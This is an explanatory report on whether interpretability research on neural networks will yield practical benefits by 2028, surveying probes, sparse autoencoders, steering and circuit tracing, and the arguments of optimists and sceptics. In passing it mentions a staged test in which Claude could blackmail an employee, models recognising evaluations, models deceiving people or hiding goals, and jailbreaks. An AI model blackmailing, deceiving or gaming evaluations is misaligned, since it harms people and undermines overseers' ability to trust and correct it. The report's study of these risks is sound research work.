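# Will Interpretability Research on Large Neural Networks Pay Off Soon?

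## What interpretability research does and what counts as a practical benefit

Interpretability research is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through many layers of simple arithmetic. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on very large networks called large language models, which produce text one small piece at a time. Interpretability researchers look at the numbers inside a network while it runs and try to work out what they represent. Many hope this will let developers catch faults that ordinary testing misses, repair a model without retraining it, or discover things about the world that a network has learned and people have not. Others doubt that much of this will happen soon, and a third group has given up on fully explaining large models and works on partial tools instead. These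 groups disagree about the evidence, and they also mean different things by "understanding" a network and by a "practical" result.

### Why nobody writes the rules

In ordinary software, a programmer writes each rule, but a neural network has no such written rules. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation, which becomes an input to neurons in the next layer. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

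Training a language model starts with random weights. A computer feeds the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next token (a word or a piece of one) with the actual one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design only this process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

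Anyone who has the model can record every weight and activation, but these numbers are unlabelled, and the model's method may be nothing like a person's. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network had learned to use a Fourier transform, which turns the numbers into waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would. Researchers recognised this strategy only in retrospect.

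In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token has a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, that the layers read from and add to. Because each layer only adds to the list, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the list at any depth as the sum of everything that earlier parts of the network wrote there. This makes the residual stream a natural place to use tools that look for information in the network or interfere with its computation.

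### Features and superposition

Some neurons in image-recognition networks respond to curves and little else, but neurons that respond to only one kind of thing seem to be rare in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in an image network that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web-server requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

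So researchers look for patterns across many neurons instead. A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to something the network has learned to represent, such as a concept. Most researchers assume that a feature is a direction, meaning a pattern with fixed relative activations, such as neuron 1 strongly and neuron 3 a little, and that the network represents several features at once by adding their patterns together. The idea is useful but somewhat imprecise. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) struggled to find a satisfactory definition of "feature", so they offered three working definitions without committing to any of them.

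"Toy Models of Superposition" is best known for showing how a network can hold more features than it has neurons by overlapping them, which is called superposition. The paper describes a tiny network trained to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When all five features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rare, it kept all five, as directions spread evenly around a circle.

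Rarity matters because features that are active together can produce errors. Neighbouring points lie 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is fully active, each neighbour seems to be active at 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees), and the two far points read −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero leaves only the true feature, at 0.69. But if two features with one point between them are fully active together, each reads 0.19 and the point between them reads 0.62. The same procedure then removes both real features and leaves a false one at 0.31. A network can tolerate such errors if they are rare. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, concludes that rare features are the natural candidates for overlap, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions.

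For large models, superposition is still a hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how much of their toy result would carry over to real networks, and more than two years later Sharkey and colleagues still left open whether the hypothesis is true or merely useful. Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues consider a single on-off neuron and four kinds of input that never occur together, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron responds to only one kind, the average prediction error (on the standard logarithmic scale) is about 0.8. If it responds to two, the error falls to about 0.7, so training favors the polysemantic neuron. This is one reason they stopped trying to build models without polysemantic neurons and instead worked on decomposing the models they had.

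### Linear probes

The simplest tool is the linear probe, a small classifier that checks activations for one property, which the researchers choose in advance. Astral Codex Ten explains it with a model of three neurons. Researchers run the model on many texts about cats, average the activations, and get, say, (0.8, 0, 0.35). That list defines a cat direction. To test a new activation they take the dot product: multiply the two lists position by position and add up. For an activation of (0.9, 0.1, 0.3) this gives

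0.8 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 + 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.825

and for (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) it gives 0.15. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe reports a cat in the first case and none in the second. In practice researchers usually fit the direction to examples with and without the property, so that it picks up what sets cat texts apart from other texts.

Probes take little compute to run and remain in daily use. Anthropic ran one on its model Claude Mythos Preview to look for evaluation awareness, a model's internal recognition that it is being tested. But a probe detects only what it was trained to detect, and its results depend on the training examples. If the cat texts happened to be chattier than the rest, the probe may have learned to detect chattiness. More generally, Sharkey and colleagues point out that probes detect correlations, and a correlation does not show that the network uses the information.

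### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find features without naming them first. It is a second network, which researchers train on the recorded activations of the model they want to study. Call one such activation x. The SAE first turns x into a much longer list f, with one entry for each possible feature:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e)$$

Here W_e is a table of weights with one row per feature, and b_e is a list of offsets. Each row works rather like a probe: it takes a dot product with x, adds an offset, and gives zero if the result is negative. The SAE then tries to rebuild the activation from f alone:

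$$x' = W_d f + b_d$$

Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, so x' is a sum of directions, each multiplied by how active its feature is, plus a constant b_d. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - x' \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on activity, weighted by a coefficient λ that the researchers choose. Activating a feature lowers the total only when it reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty. As a result, nearly all entries of f end up at zero for any given input, which is why the name includes the word "sparse".

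Suppose the dictionary of directions includes (0.8, 0, 0.35) for cats and (0.1, 0.7, 0) for kitchens. The activation (0.9, 0.7, 0.35) is the sum of the two, though this isn't obvious from looking at it. A good SAE would return a list in which only the cat and kitchen entries are nonzero.

Bricken and colleagues did this for a language model with a single layer and 512 neurons. They trained on 8 billion recorded activations, built dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features, and studied one with 4,096 features in detail. Many of those features were far easier to interpret than the neurons. At about the same time, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) described the ambitious hope behind such work, "enumerative safety", in which a complete list of a model's features would let people guarantee that it has no dangerous behaviour such as deception.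 How well the method works on very large models is a separate question.

An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations from few features, and its loss doesn't measure whether those features make sense to anyone. People or other language models label the features afterwards by looking at the inputs on which each one is most active and guessing what they share. The usual check on a label is whether it predicts when the feature will be active. Šekrst and Geld (2026) stress in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this check is weak, because a label that names a mere correlate can pass. Sharkey and colleagues add that the features an SAE finds depend on the data it was trained on, which is awkward for a method that many hoped would find a network's basic units.

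### Steering and circuit tracing

Steering changes a model's activations, whereas probes and SAEs only read them. While the model runs, researchers add a multiple of some direction to its activations, or remove that direction, and the computation continues from the altered values. Adding the cat direction to (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.55), which the probe above would flag. If the model then starts writing about cats, the direction helps cause that output. Astral Codex Ten recounts that Anthropic's researchers staged a scenario in which Claude could blackmail an employee, and found that adding a "desperation" direction made blackmail more likely. Researchers can therefore use steering to test what a direction does and to control a model, but being useful for the test does not guarantee that it works for control.

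Circuit tracing tries to follow a computation step by step. A circuit is a set of connected features or neurons that together carry out some task. Šekrst and Geld's benchmark is an experiment in which Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers first trained a replacement model, a more readable network that imitates the original's layers using sparse features. They used it to draw a graph of which features contributed to which, and the graph suggested that a "Texas" feature became active on the way to the answer "Austin". To test this hypothesis, they suppressed the Texas feature in the original model, put a California feature in its place, and got the answer "Sacramento".

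This is a very clean test, since a wrong explanation would very probably have failed it. The method's weakness is its reliance on a replacement model. Two networks can produce the same outputs in different ways, so a graph of the replacement model may not describe the original. Šekrst and Geld accept that the Sacramento result reduces this worry, because the original model gave the answer, but the features still belong to the replacement model. Each graph also takes a great deal of human effort and covers only one prompt.

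### Activation verbalisers

The newest of these tools gives its results in plain English. An activation verbaliser is a language model that reads an activation from another model and writes a description of it. Some researchers train verbalisers on questions whose answers they already know, for instance because they wrote the hidden instructions that the other model received. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, needed no known answers. Their method is a round trip:

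1. The model under study processes a text, and the researchers record an activation from one of its middle or later layers.
2. A copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives this activation in the place where the numbers for a word would normally go, and writes a short description.
3. A second, shortened copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to produce the original activation.
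4. Training adjusts both copies to make the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction small.

The verbalisers score 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 means no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect recovery.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure does not require the description to be true, or even readable. To keep it readable, they first train the verbaliser to summarise the text that came before the activation, and later penalise it for drifting from that style. The summaries alone score 0.3 to 0.4, roughly half of the final figure, so a fair part of the score may come from describing the text rather than from anything the model has inferred from it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar finding, that publicly released verbalisers largely summarise their input and rely heavily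 on invented quotations from it.

Šekrst and Geld make the more basic objection that a description can identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does, just as a shelf mark can identify a book without describing its contents. The best reply so far comes from steering. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a rhyming couplet that was heading towards "rabbit" and edited the verbaliser's description to mention a mouse instead. They then turned both versions back into activations and added the difference between them to the running model. About half the time, the line then ended in a mouse rhyme. This links the description to the output, but it does not show that "planning" is the right word for what the activation does.

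Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, report evidence on both sides from experiments on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They asked it to judge a blog author's age, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. It did better when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text, which suggests that the verbaliser can bring out something the model registers but does not report. Results on every test improved early in training. With further training, though, the descriptions became less useful for dating a book or naming the method behind a mathematical answer, even as the reconstruction score kept rising. This is roughly what one would expect from Šekrst and Geld's argument.

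### When an insight counts

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful account of what counts as a practical benefit. It defines interpretability work as actionable if it produces insights about a model that inform or guide actions towards some goal outside interpretability. An insight may be a finding, an explanation or a method, and an action is a decision that people would not have made without the insight. For example, a finding that leads a developer to drop bad training data is actionable, but a paper that finds a feature and only helps other researchers find more features is not.

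They grade such work on concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely someone has specified the action, ranging from "could inform safety research" to full implementation details. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps.

Researchers found in 2021 that certain layers of a language model work like a memory, in which a pattern in the text calls up stored information. This finding is low in both concreteness and validation. It came with no recommended action, though later researchers built on it. Proposals to check the inner workings of scientific models before people trust their predictions are high in concreteness but low in validation, because the proposed action is clear but nobody has yet shown that it helps. Methods that use the memory finding to edit particular facts in a model's weights are high in both. The same group includes a project that drew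 new chess concepts out of AlphaZero, a chess program stronger than any human, and showed that human players could learn them. It also includes Anthropic's use of internal activations in an alignment audit, which investigated whether Claude had hidden or unwanted goals or behaviours. The scheme does not include the remaining combination, a vague action with strong evidence, presumably because nobody can test an unspecified action.

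Validation has to matter more than the other dimension here, because under the definition alone, even a useless action counts if somebody took it because of an insight.

The hardest requirement to check is that people would not have taken the same action without the research. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in other languages. Descriptions from a verbaliser suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user was really a foreign speaker. This led researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. The insight had a practical consequence, but the announcement does not address whether an engineer would have found the same fault within a day by simply searching the data for mismatched languages. Without that information,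 we can't tell how much the verbaliser contributed.

Orgad and colleagues think that too little of the field's work produces a practical benefit, and they blame incentives first. Journals and conferences accept papers for a new method alone, while reviewers may dismiss an application as "merely engineering". In other areas of machine learning, a new method has to beat older ones on a shared test, but interpretability has few such tests. Many studies also use small models and artificial tasks, often predicting a single token, and don't compare their methods with other approaches. Even a good method may go unused because applying it takes specialist knowledge and usually requires access to a model's weights, which the developers of the most capable systems tend to keep private.

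Their one figure on the scale of the problem comes from a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. For 21.8% of the submitted papers, at least one reviewer flagged the work as insufficiently actionable. People who submit to such a workshop have presumably tried to make their work actionable, so the share across the whole field may well be higher. But a single unconvinced reviewer was enough to put a paper in the count. The figure is therefore rough, and shows little more than that the complaint is common even among people who care about the goal.

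Some researchers reject practical benefit as the standard. David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, defends curiosity-driven research, arguing that nobody can yet tell which techniques will be useful. Orgad and colleagues do not dispute this. They want the field to track practical results, and they accept that exploratory work may produce none for years. That seems like the right policy for a science, but it does not settle whether practical results will come soon.

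### Three separate questions

People debating interpretability often conflate whether a network can be understood, whether that understanding is useful, and whether it is more useful than methods that take fewer resources. These questions can have different answers.

Understanding a network does not always bring a practical benefit. Researchers worked out the modular-addition network's strategy in detail, but nobody needed a neural network to do modular addition. A method can also be useful without explaining much. A probe for evaluation awareness can give a safety team reason to distrust a test result, even if the team has almost no idea how the model came to represent the situation as a test.

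Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals with it. Under this definition, a single successful repair would count as understanding. An optimist could then cite the repair and a sceptic the behaviour that is still unpredictable, and both would be using the word correctly. It is clearer to use "understanding" only for knowledge of how the network works, and to treat whether a repair works as a separate question.

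Whether a developer should use an interpretability method depends on how it compares with simpler methods. Many of these are black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, such as asking the model directly, rewriting its instructions, or testing it on thousands of cases. Others, such as further training on new examples, change the weights without explaining them. The simpler method that a new one has to beat is called its baseline. Orgad and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers too often compare their methods only with one another, a practice they call "grading on a curve". If someone uses SAE features to make a model refuse harmful requests, they propose testing whether this works better than a well-written instruction or a little extra training. A method can fail this test even if it reveals something true and leads to a real improvement.

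In this report, "soon" and "near-term" mean by about the end of 2028, two years from December 2026. That is long enough for developers to make a technique from an existing research paper part of how they test or repair their models, and for outsiders to check whether it helps. It is probably too short for a method that nobody has invented yet. The definition excludes later results, even a great scientific achievement such as a complete account of a large model in 2040.

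## The optimists: why understanding networks could pay off soon

The best-known case for optimism is Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that seeing clearly inside a model had often felt like a very distant goal, but that several recent results, especially on circuits, had convinced him that researchers were now on the right track.

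### A brain scan for AI

Amodei worries most that models will deceive people. Developers check for this by questioning a model and watching what it does. He compares this to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, where the answer may be informative but nobody should rely on it. When he wrote, nobody had solid evidence of a model in real use deceiving people to gain power, and he thought this was partly because nobody could catch a model thinking about it. People had only abstract arguments to go on, which some found compelling and others laughable. A reliable way to inspect a model's internals might settle the question either way.

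Amodei expects other benefits too. Users can often trick a model into ignoring its safety rules (a "jailbreak"), and developers learn of each trick only when somebody finds it. If they could see inside the model, they might block such tricks systematically and work out what dangerous knowledge it has. Banks could use models for mortgage decisions, where the law requires an explanation. But a rejected applicant probably wants something better than a list of active features, and Amodei doesn't say what kind of explanation would satisfy the law. Biologists could find out what a model has learned from DNA and protein sequences, which it may predict well without adding to anyone's understanding of biology.

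In the long run he wants developers to be able to examine a model much as a doctor scans a patient, prescribes a drug, and scans again to see whether it is working. They would check the model for tendencies to lie or seek power, vulnerability to jailbreaks and many other problems, then retrain it and check again. He adds in a footnote that the scan has to stay independent of training, because a model that developers train to pass it may only appear healthy. Even using the results to adjust the training leaks a little information each time, so he advises against doing this too often.

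Amodei acknowledges that much work remains. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million is at most 3%. Researchers had traced only a few circuits, by hand, and he expected there to be millions. He also admits that even a complete list of features and circuits would leave open how to use it. The closest he came to practical evidence was an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and other teams hunted for it. Several succeeded, and interpretability tools helped some of them, but the exercise doesn't show that those teams needed the tools.

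Amodei, the most prominent optimist, would "bet strongly" that interpretability will reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced models within 5 to 10 years. That means between 2030 and 2035, well past the end of 2028, although Anthropic also set a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. Amodei feared that interpretability might still come too late, because he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. He therefore sees a race between interpretability and the models' growing abilities, though not an all-or-nothing one, since each advance lets developers diagnose more faults. He also wants the United States to restrict chip exports to China. He believes this could give democracies a lead of a year or two, and that they could use part of it to get interpretability ready.

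### The advantage over biology

Goodfire, a San Francisco start-up that sells interpretability tools, makes a more general case in *On Optimism for Interpretability*. Its chief executive, Eric Ho, starts with an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that made the chatbot flatter its users and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's expert testers had felt before the release that something was "off", but they had no good way to investigate. Ho thinks proper debugging tools would have let them trace the problem to a specific change in the model. One such tool would compare a model's internals before and after an update, which should help most when nobody knows what to look for. He also wants developers to be able to repair the faults they find, and Goodfire hopes to guide models during training.

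Ho's best argument is that biologists have made great progress in understanding living things despite poor measurements and limited experiments, while researchers who study a neural network can record every number in it, change any of them, and rerun the experiment as often as their budget allows. In Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Bau, the defender of curiosity-driven research, likewise says that a neuroscientist may need five years to look at a handful of neurons, while a computer scientist can look at billions of signals within minutes. But he adds that sifting through them is then the hard part. Perfect access removes one of the obstacles biologists face, but it isn't clear that this is the main one, since they have a complete record of the human genome and still don't know what much of it does.

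Ho also points out that few people work on interpretability, by his guess fewer than 150 full-time worldwide, whereas computer vision and language processing went from academic curiosities to major technologies within a few years of scaling up. This comparison assumes that interpretability will respond to money and people in the same way. Those fields had shared tests that showed which methods worked best. Interpretability has few such tests, as Orgad and colleagues complained, and without them a larger field could produce more methods that nobody can rank.

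He writes in the essay that success "is not guaranteed", that the timeline is uncertain, and that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour people can ultimately explain. By contrast, *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, introduces him as predicting that people will fully decode neural networks by 2028. His arguments support the essay's cautious position better than they support that prediction.

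### Olah's hopes and doubts

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, did much to start the systematic study of networks' inner workings, first at Google and then at OpenAI. His *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) describes what he hopes could become possible if researchers first deal with superposition and then find a way to scale their methods to large models.

One reason for his hope is that the same features and circuits seem to form in networks with different designs and training data. If so, researchers who work out a circuit in one network may recognise it in the next instead of starting again.

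But Olah has also said that networks are very easy to misunderstand. His more serious doubt, quoted in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, is that a large fraction of what is in a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". A shortage of researchers or computing power only delays understanding, but adding more of either would not reveal this dark matter if it exists. It could also contain the faults that Amodei wants to find.

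### From small models to large ones

Most optimists argue that methods that reveal the structure in small networks should work in large ones too. Their reasoning varies in detail, but it is roughly that networks learn regularities because this is an efficient way to make predictions, and that large networks will contain much the same structure as small ones because all networks learn from the same world.

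There is good evidence for the first two steps. Goodfire has collected many examples: language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in loops, image models place colours on smooth surfaces by hue and brightness, and Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, contains a recognisable tree of life. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, says that almost every language model arranges emotions on a wheel by how pleasant and intense they are, as some psychologists do. He thinks the field's reputation for studying only toy models is out of date, and says that Goodfire has repeated one of its methods on models as large as Kimi K3, which has trillions of parameters.

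In these examples, though, researchers knew what shape to look for and could tell when they had found it, because people already had calendars, colour charts and a tree of life. Nobody has a comparable reference to guide a search for deception or to check the result against.

The conclusion about methods is also less well supported than the premises about structure, and the field's history counts against it. In image networks, researchers found neurons that detected cars by looking for wheels underneath, but few neurons in language models were this readable. Sparse autoencoders then did better on small language models. According to Astral Codex Ten, though, by 2024 and 2025 methods that had worked on simplified models were failing on real ones. Different teams got different maps of the same model, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" could also respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text,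 or to text with no logical connection to God. So even if the structure was there, two promising methods ran into trouble when researchers moved to harder models.

### The crossword argument

Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, thinks that interpretability should get easier as it goes along. He made the case in October 2026 in an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which the blogger Zvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes at length. Cammarata compares a network to a crossword, in which each answer supplies letters for the others. Once researchers know what a neuron's neighbours do, there are fewer things that the neuron itself could be doing. Large models even help, he says, because their neurons have narrower jobs that are easier to recognise. He concludes that understanding a whole network may be easier than picking out only the parts that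 matter for, say, deception. His argument has four steps:

1. Networks learn by a single principle, or nearly so, and nothing prevents researchers from studying their neurons by ordinary scientific methods.
2. With modern models and tools, this goes much better than most people expect.
3. Each explanation constrains the others, so the work gets easier as the map fills in.
4. Studying a network's own neurons and connections might therefore be most of what people need, possibly in the near term.

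Cammarata calls the last step "highly speculative". The first two steps depend on his disputed finding that most neurons in large language models have one main function, but the third is worth considering even for people who reject that finding.

A crossword gets easier as you fill it in because a wrong answer soon clashes with the letters of another. Descriptions of neurons are much looser. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron for the righteousness people feel when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. This could fit with many different descriptions of neighbouring neurons, and a wrong description might make the next wrong one look more plausible. For the argument to work, researchers need tests strict enough to expose bad explanations before they build on them.

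It also assumes that the meaning of the whole follows from the meanings of the parts. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, doubts this. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports an example in which a neuron that recognises pointed objects could contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with something that represents socks. It is hard to know which combinations matter because there are so many. GPT-2 XL, an early language model that Cammarata studied, has 307,200 neurons and therefore about 47 billion pairs of neurons, not counting larger groups. Nearly all of these pairs are surely uninteresting.

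Developers also keep replacing their models, so a half-finished map is of limited use unless much of it carries over to the next model. The crossword argument therefore depends on Olah's observation that the same features recur. If the argument is right, each correct explanation should take less work as the map fills in, both within one model and from one model to the next, and researchers can check whether it does.

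### AI agents as researchers

If a large network contains millions of circuits, people might never finish tracing them by hand. Many optimists now expect AI agents to do the work instead. In a statement reproduced in Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #215*, Cammarata expects researchers to solve interpretability by the time people need it most, "and possibly quite soon, as automated scientists keep improving".

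Balsam says interpretability might suit AI agents because it consists largely of forming a hypothesis about a network, testing it, and trying again, on a system too complicated for anyone to hold in their head. Goodfire built an agent called Silico for its own researchers and now sells it for $1,000 a month. That covers five to ten experiments a week that the agent runs by itself, so each costs very roughly $25 to $50. Balsam says that in a one-day event at Goodfire, staff used Silico to build leading classifiers for biological risks in protein models, and to remove half the parameters from some models without hurting their performance. These results are impressive if they hold up, but Goodfire is reporting on its own product.

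The argument assumes that a shortage of labour holds the field back, which is clearly true in part. But agents can produce explanations faster than people can check them, and the usual check on a feature's label is weak, as Šekrst and Geld argue. Balsam himself says that Goodfire's researchers had to write their own judgement into Silico's instructions, and that users need to know when to push back against an agent. He also thinks the field has become good at reading networks but hasn't worked out how to reorganise them so that they work properly. Agents will help most with the parts of the work that people already know how to do.

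Automation also affects the two versions of "soon" differently. If agents double the speed of interpretability research, a tool that would have arrived in 2030 might arrive in 2028. But the same agents can speed up the development of new models, and if both double in speed, interpretability gains no ground in Amodei's race. Using AI agents to look for deception in AI models also requires someone to establish first that the agents' own reports are honest.

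### Microscopes, steam engines and DNA

Optimists also appeal to the history of science. Ho compares interpretability to the microscope, which is useful for diagnosis but did far more good by changing what people knew about biology. Hyperdimensional's example is the steam engine. People used steam engines for a long time without understanding them, and their attempts to understand them led to thermodynamics. Contrary Research, an investment firm's research site, uses the example of genetics. Before 1953, scientists knew the laws of inheritance but not the mechanism. The discovery of DNA's structure that year led to molecular biology and genetic engineering, and by 2023 to a biotechnology market worth $1.5 trillion.

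The argument is that learning how something works has repeatedly brought large benefits that nobody foresaw, so it will probably do so for neural networks too. But these examples are famous and were chosen because they were successes. A fair sample would include the mechanisms that people worked out in detail and never found a use for. The benefits can also take decades to arrive, and the biotechnology figure comes seventy years after the discovery. If nobody can predict what the benefits will be, it is hard to see how anyone could predict that they will arrive by 2028. History gives a good reason to fund interpretability research, but very little reason to expect quick results from it. The steam engine is even partly a counterexample, because people got a great deal of use out of it before they had the theory.

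### Who stands to gain

Several of these optimists have a financial or professional stake in the answer. Anthropic was among the investors when Goodfire raised $50 million in April 2025, the month of Amodei's essay. In SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025), Amodei calls this kind of research "among the best bets" for making networks understandable. In his essay, he openly states that Anthropic invests in interpretability start-ups and wants to use interpretability for a commercial advantage, especially in industries that value explanations. Goodfire's main promise is still a research problem, but a further funding round valued the company at $1.25 billion in February 2026, a figure that IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* also reports.

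The optimists also know one another well. Cammarata works for Goodfire, and Olah advises it. Olah commented on drafts of Ho's and Amodei's essays, and Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, also commented on Amodei's. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four strangers would be. But Ho, Olah and Balsam have all volunteered doubts that bring them no commercial benefit, and some of the warmest praise for Cammarata's essay came from employees of OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic. According to a comment Zvi quotes, though, many of these admirers did not work on interpretability, and the people who did were much calmer about the essay.

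## The sceptics: why understanding networks may not pay off soon

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) replied sharply to Amodei's essay the following month in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They advise putting less money and effort into this research and planning as if it will fail. Dan Hendrycks works at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, so he too worries about dangerous models. He and Laura Hiscott object to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network from the bottom up through its neurons, features and circuits, but not to every method that looks inside a network.

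### Weather without molecules

Hendrycks and Hiscott think large neural networks are complex systems, in which a huge number of parts affect one another weakly and the whole behaves in ways that a few parts would not. They think this is why the networks work so well. They note that scientists don't usually study such systems part by part. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule in the air, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up what each neuron contributed. A driver who picks one parking space over the next often can't say why, because countless small influences went into the choice. A model's choices may be similar, in which case there is no short list of reasons to find.

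*The limited upside of interpretability* goes further, suggesting that an advanced AI's behaviour in the world may be computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can predict it faster than by running the system in that same environment. Even a perfect account of the internals would then be a poor guide to what the system will do. Part of the explanation may also lie outside the network. If a model's strategy is to open a recipe book and follow it, the weights won't show which dish it will make.

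The best reply is *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, in which Dmitry borrows an idea from physics. Engineers can work out whether a bridge will stand by treating it as rods and joints. They can ignore the vibrating crystals in the steel because these affect the bridge only through a few large-scale quantities, such as heat and strain. Networks may separate into scales in the same way, with simple circuits for matching names at the bottom, representations of grammar or chess positions higher up, and deception near the top. If only a handful of high-level processes are active for each token, checking them all might take little computing power. Dmitry calls this a "plausible myth" and doesn't give it better than even odds, but a realistic possibility is enough to answer the claim that interpretability can't work.

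The weather example also helps his side more than it first seems to. Meteorologists can ignore molecules because they have temperature, pressure and humidity, and equations that connect them. Nobody has a comparable list of quantities for neural networks, and finding one will require looking inside them. The complexity of networks is therefore a good reason not to study them neuron by neuron, but it is a weaker argument against looking inside them at all.

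### A terabyte in a paragraph

The weights of a leading model take up several terabytes. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could distil its behaviour into a kilobyte, which is about a paragraph of text. If that were possible, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model to begin with. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who remarked in 2018 that if people could use simple rules to tell whether a picture contains a pedestrian, they would have solved that problem long ago. A short explanation has to leave something out, and it will tend to leave out the unusual cases that no simple rule covers, which are often the ones in which a model does something dangerous.

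Existing explanations of how networks work are long. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who later co-founded the French Center for AI Safety, discusses a circuit that researchers traced in GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by today's standards. The circuit leads the model to complete a sentence with "Mary" instead of "John". Segerie reckons that explaining the circuit and the method properly would take a three-hour video, and that the viewer still wouldn't learn why the model was considering those two names.

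But a diagnosis can be useful without being a complete explanation. Untranslated answers in the training data caused the language-switching fault in Claude Opus 4.6, and that explanation fits in a sentence however large the model is. Developers usually want to understand one behaviour, and the compression argument only rules out a short account of everything a model does.

This reply works for finding faults but not for ruling them out. To declare a model free of dangerous tendencies, developers would need to know that their explanation had left out nothing important, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think they can't know that. Amodei wants his brain scan to do both, but the compression argument is a much stronger objection to using it to rule faults out.

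### Techniques that came and went

Hendrycks and Hiscott also appeal to the record. In their telling, one technique after another has caused excitement and then disappointed:

- **Feature visualisation** (2015) produces pictures of what makes a neuron in an image network respond. A few were strikingly clear, such as one of whiskers, but typical ones are strange and abstract.
- **Saliency maps** highlight the parts of an image that matter to a network's decision. Researchers later found that some maps barely changed when they replaced layers of the network with random values, so the maps could hardly have been showing what the network had learned.
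- **Top examples** are the sentences that activate a neuron most. In 2021, researchers found a compelling pattern in such sentences for a neuron in the language model BERT, but it vanished when they switched to a different collection of text.
- **Circuit analysis** of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, took Google DeepMind months in 2023. It found a group of components involved in one task, but they explained less of the model's performance after a slight change to the task's format.
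- **Sparse autoencoders** were the latest disappointment when the essay came out, since Google DeepMind had just given them lower priority after they lost to a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

People closer to the work have said similar things. Astral Codex Ten reports that using these feature maps for practical tasks, such as detecting lies, generally worked no better than simpler methods. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda admits that he didn't learn much from his team's work on SAEs in the first half of 2024.

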